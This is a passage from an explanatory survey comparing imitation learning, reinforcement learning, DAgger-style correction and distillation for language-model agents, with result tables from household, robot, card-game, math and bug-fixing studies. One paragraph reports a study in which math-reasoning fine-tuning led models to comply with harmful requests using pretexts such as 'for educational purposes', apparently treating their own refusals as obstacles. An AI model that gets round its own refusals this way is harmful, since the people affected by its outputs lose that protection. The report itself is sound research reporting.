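All three rules predict the recorded pulls perfectly, so the first factor on the right is the same for each, and they differ only in how plausible the learner found them at the start. If the label rule starts out 50 times as plausible as the colour rule, it is still 50 times as plausible after a thousand recordings of the same lock. Fine-tuning a neural network doesn't follow this formula exactly, and it can damage what the model knew before. But the formula explains why pretraining should matter most in situations that the demonstrations leave out.

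Pretraining does not by itself stop compounding error. An agent that follows the label rule but occasionally pulls a wrong lever will fail on a long new lock as often as a clone with the same error rate fails on a familiar one. A language model may have learned from pretraining how to respond to an error message that no demonstration contained, but cloning successful episodes gives it no practice in doing so.

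### Household tasks described in text

The first tests of the argument on language-model agents used simulated housework. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of tasks that an agent can carry out either in a visual simulator or in a text version of the same rooms. In the text version, the agent might read that the bin contains an egg and reply "take egg from garbagecan". There are 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The *seen* test has 140 tasks in rooms from the training set, with the objects in different places. The *unseen* test has 134 tasks of the same six types in rooms that the agent has never visited.

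The agent BUTLER used pretrained word representations but no pretrained language model, and learned by DAgger from a programmed expert. The best of eight training runs solved 40% of the seen tasks and 35% of the unseen ones in text. In the visual simulator, BUTLER solved 19% and 10%. With perfect object recognition and movement it would have solved 37% and 26%, so most of the drop from text to the simulator came from errors in seeing and moving.

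Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 345 million parameters, by cloning on the text version. One agent learned from all 3,553 demonstrations and another from 42, about seven per type of task. They then let the second agent practise and added its successful attempts to its training data. They also tested the agents on goals people wrote in their own words, such as "warm up apple to put in fridge" instead of the standard "put a hot apple in fridge". The table shows success rates in percent.

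| Agent | Seen | Unseen | Seen, free wording | Unseen, free wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without a pretrained language model, 3,553 demonstrations | 10 | 9 | – | – |
| BUTLER, 50,000 episodes with an expert | 40 | 35 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 42 demonstrations | 47 | 40 | 17 | 22 |
| GPT-2, 42 demonstrations and practice | 69 | 60 | 32 | 37 |
| GPT-2, 3,553 demonstrations | 91 | 95 | 42 | 57 |

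With 42 demonstrations, the GPT-2 agent did slightly better than BUTLER did after 50,000 episodes. This comparison overstates the effect of pretraining, because GPT-2 is also a different network that reads more of the episode so far. Demonstrations still mattered after pretraining, since the full set raised success in unseen rooms from 40% to 95%. The smaller agent gained 20 points from practice, which suggests that imitation had left it with mistakes it could still learn to avoid.

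The fully trained agent did at least as well in new rooms as in familiar ones, but new wording cut its success in unseen rooms from 95% to 57%. All the demonstrations had used the standard wording, so fine-tuning never required the model to connect other phrasings to the same actions, even though a model trained on ordinary text should find a phrase like "warm up apple" easy to understand.

### Whether the meaning of words carries over

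Separating the effect of pretraining from that of the network's design requires training the same network with and without the pretrained weights. Li, Puig and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), using 20,000 demonstrations from a planning program in VirtualHome, a three-dimensional household simulator. Their hardest test combined familiar things in new ways. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in training, but the agent had to put a plate in the fridge only during the test.

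| Version of the agent | Familiar tasks, % | New combinations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Same network, trained from scratch | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| Pretrained weights frozen, only the other parts trained | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, with the words of the input averaged together | 74.0 | 2.0 |

Pretraining added 11 points on new combinations and nothing on familiar tasks, as expected from the argument. The network's ability to read its input word by word mattered more, because without it the agent almost never solved a new combination. The paper's headline improvement of 43.6% is relative to older types of network, so it reflects both pretraining and network design.

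A second experiment counts against the usual explanation for the gain, that GPT-2 supplies knowledge of what words mean. Li and colleagues replaced every word with another one chosen at random, so that "put one fork on the table" might become "brought wise character trees fine yet". If the agent relied on word meanings, its success rate should have dropped sharply. With 500 demonstrations, it solved 18.6% of the new combinations, compared with 22.2% for ordinary text. With 20,000, the two rates were nearly equal, at 58.8% and 58.2%. GPT-2 therefore seems to have contributed a general ability to process sequences more than knowledge of word meanings. Today's models contain far more knowledge than GPT-2, and agents built on them may make more use of it.

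In its remaining failures, the agent either acted on the wrong object, for example by putting cutlets in the fridge instead of salmon, or never found or touched the right one.

### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a pretrained image-and-text model that developers fine-tune to output robot actions. The hope is that such models "transfer web knowledge to robotic control", as the subtitle of an early example, *RT-2* (2023), puts it. The web contains pictures and descriptions of many objects that no robot has handled. Pretrained vision can be essential in new places, as it was for the pouring robot in the earlier experiments on demonstration variety.

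Recent models score very well on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The model in *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, averaged over five groups of tasks. Diffusion Policy, an older method, averaged 72.4% on four of those groups. However, the newer model was trained and tested on the same groups of tasks. A robot that recognised the scene and repeated the recorded movement would pass such a test.

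*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% mainly to memorised links between the training set and fixed movements, and argues that they don't demonstrate an understanding of the instructions. Its replacement test changes the tasks after training. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which uses the test, lists four kinds of change: the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, and the task itself. Each model makes 20 attempts at each of 10 tasks, or 200 attempts for each kind of change in each group of tasks. With 200 attempts, chance alone can move a success rate of 50% by about seven points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

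Separate scores are useful because web knowledge should help with some of these changes more than others. A model that has seen thousands of pictures of mugs has a good chance of recognising a new one, but text and pictures contain much less information about how to move an arm when the mug is further to the left.

### The claim that imitation memorises

Fine-tuned language models allow a cleaner test of the same suspicion, because the researcher can state a new rule in the prompt and check whether the model follows it. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave some supervised fine-tuning to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for both.

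In the card game Chu and colleagues used, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their second task, the model had to find its way through city streets by following directions. It answered with compass directions such as "north" during training, but had to answer with turns such as "left" in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, by swapping black cards for red ones and New York for other cities. The table shows results in percent after each change. For the switch from compass directions to turns, they are the share of correct steps.

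| Change after training | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Turns instead of compass directions, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Turns instead of compass directions, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
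| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More imitation made the model worse under every change, and reinforcement learning made it better. The benefit varied a lot, though. On the card game with new values, the model trained by reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the time. The last row shows a large gain, but the test was probably small, since the percentages match 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18. Even with 91.8% of steps correct, a model would complete only about 42% of ten-step routes if it could not undo mistakes.

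Part of the gain on the card game also depended on feedback during the task. A checking program commented on each answer, and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new card values by 6.0 points when the model had up to ten tries, but by 0.5 points when it had only one.

Reinforcement learning also needed imitation to get started. Without any supervised fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed, because the Llama model gave long, rambling responses that earned no reward. When Chu and colleagues started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its ability to follow new rules.

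Later studies changed the supervised training, and in several of them the gap closed. The outcome depends on whether the instructions vary during training, how many demonstrations there are, who produced them, whether they include reasoning, how long training lasts, and how capable the model is initially.

### Instructions that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,981 expert moves with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt renamed the commands, using 1 for up and 2 for down, for example. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the old commands and none with the new ones.

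In a control test, Lin and colleagues kept the new names in the prompt but made the game accept only the old ones, and Qwen's success rate returned to 93%. Qwen could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. This makes sense because the instructions had been identical in every training example, so reading them had never helped to predict the expert's move. A network can ignore a part of its input that never changes, just as a learner with recordings of only one lock can ignore its labels.

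The remedy was to vary the instructions. Each training example used random words in place of the four commands, and the prompt stated what each word meant. For the card game, the training examples used several different values for the face cards. The table shows Qwen's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, old commands | Sokoban, three sets of new commands | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
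|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0, 0, 0 | 23 | 6 |
| Answers only, varied instructions | 91 | 92, 89, 84 | 71 | 7 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 73, 80, 22 | 90 | 86 |
| Worked reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 97, 98, 100 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief imitation | 90 | 76, 69, 55 | 80 | 80 |

Varied instructions solved the problem in Sokoban, where the new commands only renamed the moves. They did little for Chu and colleagues' own version of the card game, because values above 10 lead to sums that were not in the training data. Solving the problem there required demonstrations that included the reasoning as well as the answer.

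These results probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because Lin and colleagues report the version of each model with the best average score across the tests, including the changed ones. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak, since their run on Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. Imitation still struggled with harder versions of the tasks, and the best result was 40% on a larger grid with two boxes instead of one.

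### Demonstrations that include the reasoning

Worked reasoning can also carry over to subjects outside the demonstrations. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, before any instruction training, on about 20,000 math problems and then tested it on other subjects. They compared several kinds of solution:

| Training data | Competition math, % | Programming, % | Graduate-level science, % |
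|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| A larger model's long reasoning and final solution | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same final solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| People's short solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

The last row is the most informative. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which requires trying combinations, checking them and going back when one fails. The game contains no science and hardly any mathematics, so the improvement must come from searching and checking. The benefit depended on what the starting model already knew. The game data barely improved competition math for InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at reasoning.

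Training on the human-written solutions made the model much worse at programming. Ren and colleagues describe these solutions as short, of mixed quality and missing steps. An experiment that used only such data would suggest that imitation doesn't generalise.

Training for longer also changed the result. After one pass through the data, math scores were much higher, but scores in other subjects rose only slightly or fell. With further passes, scores in the other subjects often dipped and then rose above their starting level. For the same number of training updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Doubling the learning rate and training for 16 passes eventually lowered scores in all subjects.

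Ren and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same data, and the larger models improved more in other subjects. The smallest model improved little or got worse even at math. It learned to write long answers like its teacher's but did not solve more problems.

Unwanted habits can carry over too. After training on math reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests more often, even though the training problems had nothing to do with safety. Justifications such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3% of the trained model's responses to such requests, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and had come to treat its own refusals as obstacles.

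### The weight on unlikely words

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the fault in the training loss. The usual loss, −log p, pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely. For a token with probability p, the push on the network's score for that token is 1 − p. Wu and colleagues multiply the loss for each token by p, which they treat as a constant, so the push becomes

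p(1 − p)

This halves the push on a token with a probability of 50%, from 0.5 to 0.25, and cuts the push on a token with a probability of 1% from 0.99 to about 0.01. The model therefore learns little from the parts of a demonstration that it would be very unlikely to write itself.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 math problems raised average accuracy on five math tests from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the reweighted loss raised it to 31.6%. The tests covered the same subject as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle changed rules. The training data also came from the same family of human-written solutions that had harmed Ren and colleagues' models, so some of the improvement may come from ignoring poor examples.

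The reweighted cloning update has the same form as the average policy-gradient update on the gentle lock, so it is just as slow to correct an overconfident model. If a misleading label has made the correct lever very unlikely, ordinary cloning would quickly correct the mistake from a single recording, but the reweighted version would hardly respond to that recording. Lin and colleagues tried other ways of keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original. These helped with new instructions, but less than varying the instructions did.

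### Who produced the demonstrations, and how many

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each question, while supervised fine-tuning often uses only one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains the gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 math problems and measured its average score on 12 tests in other areas, such as planning, science and everyday reasoning. The demonstrations came either from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

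| Training on math problems | Average score on the other tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 attempts per problem | 43.8 |
| One solution per problem, from the stronger model | 34.9 |
| One solution per problem, from the model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 |
| As many attempts as reinforcement learning used, from the stronger model | 36.7 |
| As many attempts, from the model trained by reinforcement learning | 43.7 |
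| As many attempts, 90% from that model and 10% from the stronger one | 44.4 |

Matching the number of attempts closed the gap, but only when most of the demonstrations came from a model close to the learner. The final mixture's 0.6-point lead over reinforcement learning is not reliable, because it is about the size of its standard error. Hou and colleagues also didn't repeat the training runs to measure how much scores vary. In a second experiment, on Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored about the same as reinforcement learning (42.6 and 42.5).

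The matched set contained about 138,000 attempts, and about 98,600 of them had a wrong final answer. Including these still helped slightly, perhaps because a failed attempt can contain many correct steps. Repeating a smaller set of attempts for the same amount of computation gave worse results. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found repetition useful, but eight different attempts at one problem also repeat the problem while varying the solution.

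To explain why variety helps, Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the solution methods in the data and found 138. Most were rare, and larger sets contained more of the rare ones. When they removed the rare methods from the training data, correct answers using such methods on one of the other tests fell from 108 to 40. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that reinforcement learning spreads probability evenly over all the correct methods, since each earns the same reward. Cloning reproduces the frequencies in the data, so it fails on problems that need a method the data rarely contain.

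The average scores need careful interpretation because three of the 12 tests account for about eight of the ten points that reinforcement learning added. One of the three, MMLU-Pro, has ten possible answers per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, and training on one solution per problem from the stronger model lowered it to 1.1%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give answers in a form that could be scored. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning.

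In these two studies, the supervised methods that matched reinforcement learning also depended on it. Lin and colleagues first trained a Qwen3-8B model by reinforcement learning on each task. They then collected its worked reasoning, keeping only the correct answers from 16 attempts per question. Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from a model trained in the same way. Another model could then learn the ability by imitation without further reward, but only after the first model had made the attempts needed to learn it.

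## Training on the agent's own mistakes with expert corrections and reward

Supervised training gives the agent a correct action at every step, but only in situations the expert reached. Reinforcement learning trains the agent in situations it reaches on its own, often with only a pass or fail to learn from. Several methods combine the two by asking an expert what to do in the agent's own situations or by letting the agent practise from situations the expert reached.

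Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe the main methods as versions of one update, which maximises

E[w(s, a) · log π(a|s)]

The methods differ in whose states s they train on, whose actions a they use, and what weight w they give each state-action pair. In the table, the student is the model being trained and the teacher is the expert, usually a stronger language model.

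| Method | States | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | How much better the attempt did than average |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | log(teacher's probability / student's probability) |
| DAgger | A mixture of both | Teacher's | 1 |

Suppose an agent types an invalid date while booking a flight and gets an error message. Supervised fine-tuning has no example of that page. Reinforcement learning trains on the page and the agent's next action, making that action more or less likely depending on how the whole booking turned out. On-policy distillation also uses the agent's next action, but weights it by how much more or less probable it is under the teacher than under the agent. DAgger adds the teacher's action on that page to the training data.

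### Letting an expert finish the attempt

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that fix software bugs. The agent reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits a patch, which can take up to 80 turns. Automatic tests then check the patch.

They first measured how far the students drift from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 50 attempts from each model on ten problems and used a separate network to turn the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. The distance between the students' histories and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The students had already trained on the expert's recordings, so cloning had not prevented the drift. The distance also counts harmless differences, such as reading files in another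 order, so it doesn't measure how much damage the drift did.

The student started each attempt, and the expert took over at a random turn between 0 and 30 to provide corrections. The expert received the history so far, with no sign that another model had produced it, and worked until the end. Attempts were kept only if the final code passed the tests, and the student trained only on the expert's turns. DAgger instead collects one expert action in each state, which makes it hard to test whether those actions would have led to a solution.

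The table shows how this affected a 32-billion-parameter student's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The student had already trained on 2,000 expert recordings.

| Further training | Bugs fixed, % |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 more expert recordings | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected attempts and 961 recordings | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected attempts and 2,000 recordings | 40.0 |
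| Corrected attempts, with training on the student's turns as well | 31.8 |
| Corrected attempts, including repetitive ones | 36.4 |

Replacing a third of the recordings with corrected attempts, while keeping the number of examples almost the same, raised the score by 4 points, or 20 bugs out of 500. That gain is about twice the standard error of a single score. This is a fairer test than the paper's headline comparison of 40.0% with 36.4% for an earlier model, SWE-smith-LM-32B. The 36.4% comes from Lauffer and colleagues' rerun of that model, whose published score is 40.2%. Their 7-billion-parameter model fixed 20.8% of bugs, compared with a published 15.2% for the earlier model of that size, but it also trained on nearly 9,000 examples instead of about 5,000.

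The last two rows show how easily a student's own attempts can spoil the data. Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all the benefit, even though every attempt had ended in a working patch. Repetitive attempts, in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row, made up only 3.6% of the data, but including them lowered the score by 3.6 points. A 7-billion-parameter student trained without filtering them out scored 11% on a related test, down from 13.3% before training. Training on its own turns made no difference for that student. An attempt that passes the tests can still contain many bad actions, and supervised training teaches the student to copy them all.

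Lauffer and colleagues also found that training the 32-billion-parameter student only on its own successful attempts lowered its score sharply. The same kind of training had raised the score of the household agent built on GPT-2 by 20 points, but that agent's attempts were much shorter, which gave it fewer chances to take useless actions.

### Taking turns with a teacher

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. At every turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, and in both cases the training data recorded what the teacher would have done. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter coding model. It took every turn in the first round of training, 80% of turns in the second, and 60% in the remaining three. Each round collected 512 new attempts and kept those that ended with a patch, whether or not the patch worked.

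They trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 34 would not run on their system. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
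| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher alternate | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Alternating beat the best of the standard methods by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. Each lead is about 17 or 18 bugs, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither lead is conclusive alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because both students showed a similar lead. All the students in these two experiments are small open models, so the scores are useful for comparing training methods but do not show what the strongest AI agents can do.

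Reinforcement learning did badly here partly because it trained on only 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the other methods drew on 2,338. Its roughly 7,000 attempts raised the smaller student's score by 0.4 points, compared with 16.1 points from at most 2,560 attempts with a teacher. The alternating method's 4.4-point lead over supervised fine-tuning may also come partly from having more data, since supervised fine-tuning used only recordings of the 684 training tasks the teacher solved. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of examples, alternating still led by 26% to 19% on a sample of 100 tasks.

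Li and colleagues found better evidence that the states were responsible by running each student without help and measuring how far its word probabilities were from the teacher's along the way. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with alternating turns it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this if fine-tuning on the teacher's path alone makes the student fit that path ever more closely but handle its own path less well.

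However, the student rarely acted alone for long, because the teacher took at least 60% of turns. The chance that the student would take five turns in a row from any given point was at most about 1%. The student therefore mostly learns to recover from one or two mistakes, and nobody has shown whether the method also prepares an agent for situations that arise only after 20 turns without help.

Only 2.1% of attempts never produced a patch, and nearly all the remaining failures were patches that didn't fix the bug. Li and colleagues identify the model's limited memory for long histories as the main remaining weakness, but that diagnosis applies only to the attempts without a patch.

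### Scoring the student's own words

In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task alone, and the teacher then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. Suppose the student gives each lever of the lock a probability of 50% at some step, while the teacher gives the correct one 99%. If the student pulls the wrong lever, the weight on that action is ln(0.01/0.50) = −3.9. If it pulls the correct one, the weight is ln(0.99/0.50) = +0.7. The student gets a separate signal for each decision, instead of one number for all 20.

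This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, while DAgger needs only the teacher's text. The other two weaknesses arise because the student controls the whole attempt.

A weak student may fail so early that most of the attempt is useless for training. On the lock, a student that pulls levers at random makes its first mistake at step 2 on average, then spends the other 18 steps in the dead state, where the teacher has nothing to teach. If the teacher takes 60% of the turns and always pulls the right lever, the agent reaches about five live steps per episode instead of two. Li and colleagues saw a similar early difference. After about 3,000 training examples, the student trained with alternating turns fixed 20% of the bugs in the 100-task sample, compared with 13% for the student trained by on-policy distillation.

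The teacher can also give bad advice. It learned to act on histories it would produce itself, so a history containing the student's mistakes may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the expert's path is to the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites experiments in which a teacher asked to continue a student's mathematical solution became less accurate as the student's part grew longer.

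Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express the trade-off as a bound. Let dₜ be the distribution of histories the student reaches at step t, and ρₜ the distribution of histories used in training. The gap between the objective the student trains on and the ideal one is at most

Σₜ [2B · TV(dₜ, ρₜ) + εₜ]

TV measures how much the two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. B is the largest possible loss, and εₜ is the average error from using the teacher's answer instead of the ideal one. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but can make εₜ large, while training on the teacher's histories does the opposite.

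Their method replays recorded teacher attempts. It stops a recording at some step, lets the student write the next action, and has the teacher score it. The environment never carries out that action, so training the student requires no tool calls, and each training example takes at most a quarter of the time. The method picks early steps more often because the student, acting on its own, would be less likely to still be on the teacher's path at later steps. It picks the fifth step about 13% as often as the first.

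The table shows average scores on six math tests for a student with 4 billion parameters that could run Python code.

| Teacher's size | Teacher's own score | Student, on-policy distillation | Student, replayed histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 8 billion | 49.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| 30 billion | 62.7 | 51.1 | 52.5 |

Replay did slightly better in all three cases, and on search tasks the two methods tied. The best teacher was the model most similar to the student, even though the largest model did much better on the tests. The histories worked best when they came from the teacher, and those from a stronger model made the student worse. Both findings fit the earlier result that demonstrations transfer best from a model like the learner.

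Liao and colleagues got better results from training on the teacher's histories than on the student's own, which seems to contradict the bug-fixing experiments. But their tasks were shorter, with at most 16 tool calls in mathematics and 4 in search, compared with up to 100 interactions in bug fixing, so the student had less time to drift away from the teacher. The student also still learned from its own actions, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's attempts reached only 46.1 with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Using the teacher's recordings saves interactions only if the recordings already exist. Here they were left over from training the teacher by reinforcement learning, which had used the tools at every step.

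Training can also keep the student's own histories but give the teacher less weight when those histories go wrong. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, found that one bad tool call often led to more, and that the student and teacher then diverged much faster than in plain text reasoning. They measure d, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities in each step, and weight step k by roughly d₁/d_k, with an upper limit. If d triples from its first-step value after a failed tool call, the teacher's influence falls to about a third, and it rises again if the student recovers.

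With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the new method raised the average score on math, science and programming tests from 20.0 to 24.2 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, and from 36.3 to 43.0 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The method also included a reward, which ordinary distillation lacked, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. Song and Zheng note that the weighting still gave better results in a version without the reward.

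### Starting from part of a correct solution

When every attempt fails and reward training stalls, the learner can start partway through a correct solution instead of copying it. It can then learn the ending first, as in the lock example.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, call this approach PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 math problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until the model had produced one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the 1,000 original problems and on 3,000 versions with a partial solution attached. The update uses only what the model wrote after the partial solution.

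They prove that if the solutions are correct and some policy in the model's range could produce them, the best policy for the mixed problems is also best for the original ones. For an idealised version of the algorithm, the remaining loss after T updates, apart from estimation error, is at most of the order of

√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T)

Here π₀ is the starting model and μ is a policy that produces the given solutions. If the model found each solution itself in at most R attempts, the KL term grows only like log R. For random guessing on the lock, it is ln 1,048,576, or about 14. Doubling the lock's length doubles this number but makes the search for a first success about a million times longer. In one constructed case, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution for ordinary reinforcement learning, but only polynomially for PrefixRL.

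PrefixRL still needs a first solution, and an agent that opens the lock by guessing takes a million episodes to find one. That solution remains useful for later training in PrefixRL, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning the agent may need just as many episodes to succeed again.

Including the computation spent on finding solutions, PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the training problems with half the computation of the strongest alternative, supervised fine-tuning on the solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher for the Llama model and about 30 higher for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the Llama model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. The advantage grew when the model had 64 attempts, so the training did more than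 make the model repeat solutions it already found often.

The model improved on whole problems even when it had trained only on partly solved ones, which a learner that treated every state separately could not do. It could also move away from the method used in the partial solutions. On one problem, these often used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which at first appeared in almost 90% of the model's continuations. During training, the model used it less and less and switched towards Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2%. Partial solutions from the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

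Applying the method to agents would require restoring the environment to the point where the solution stops. That is easy in mathematics, where the state is only text, but may be impossible with a live website.

### When copying first makes reward training worse

Setlur and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the correct solutions made the model's word choices much less varied, and that the later reward training narrowed them further. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, report that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone, whether it was fine-tuned on 10,000 or 40,000 solutions. When they fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which writes in a very different style, its accuracy fell, rose above its starting level, then slipped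 as the model overfitted.

Their method, CHORD, trains on both kinds of data at once:

loss = (1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · imitation loss

The weight μ starts high and shrinks during training. Each expert token also gets a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for it, so the model learns little from tokens whose probability is close to 1 or 0. Like the earlier reweighted loss, this weighting makes an overconfident model slow to correct its mistakes.

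Other experiments found that imitation was necessary before reward training, as with the card game in which every run without it failed. The starting success rate probably explains much of the conflict. Qwen could already solve some math problems in its own way, and copying disrupted that, whereas an agent that never succeeds has no working method to disrupt. Song and Zheng add that an early check can be misleading, because *RL Starts before RL* found that on-policy distillation before reward training raised accuracy only slightly at first but led to a larger advantage later. That comparison did not count the resources used for distillation.

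### Learning from consequences without a reward

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the flight-booking example, train agents on the environment's responses in an approach called *early experience*. At each state in the expert's recordings, the untrained agent suggests several actions of its own. The researchers carry out each one and record what happens. They then use the results in one of two ways:

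- **Predicting outcomes:** the model learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, for example the error message after an invalid date. It then trains on the expert's recordings as usual.
- **Explaining choices:** the model compares the outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation and the expert's action together.

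The table shows success rates in percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Before training | Imitation only | With predicted outcomes | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Household tasks, out-of-domain test | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
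| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions beat plain imitation in all eight environments with each of three models. Predicting outcomes helped most in environments that behave regularly, and explanations helped most when the agent has to plan around constraints. For household tasks, the gain was larger on the out-of-domain test than on the ordinary one. Experience of states off the expert's path should matter most on the out-of-domain test, although the agent collected that experience only one step away from the path.

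The model needed to see real outcomes. When it wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its score on the shopping task fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. With real outcomes, training on an eighth of the demonstrations outperformed imitation on the full set.

This method requires extra interaction with the environment. The agent's experiments can take ten times as many steps as the expert's recordings, and each experiment requires returning to the same state to try another action. The method is also far from solving web navigation, since the best agent on WebArena still failed more than 90% of the time.

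Starting GRPO from models trained this way also led to higher final scores on the household, shopping and search tasks than starting it from models trained only by imitation. Starting it from the pretrained model gave the lowest scores on all three, as one would expect when that model almost never completes a purchase.

### Robots that practise under supervision

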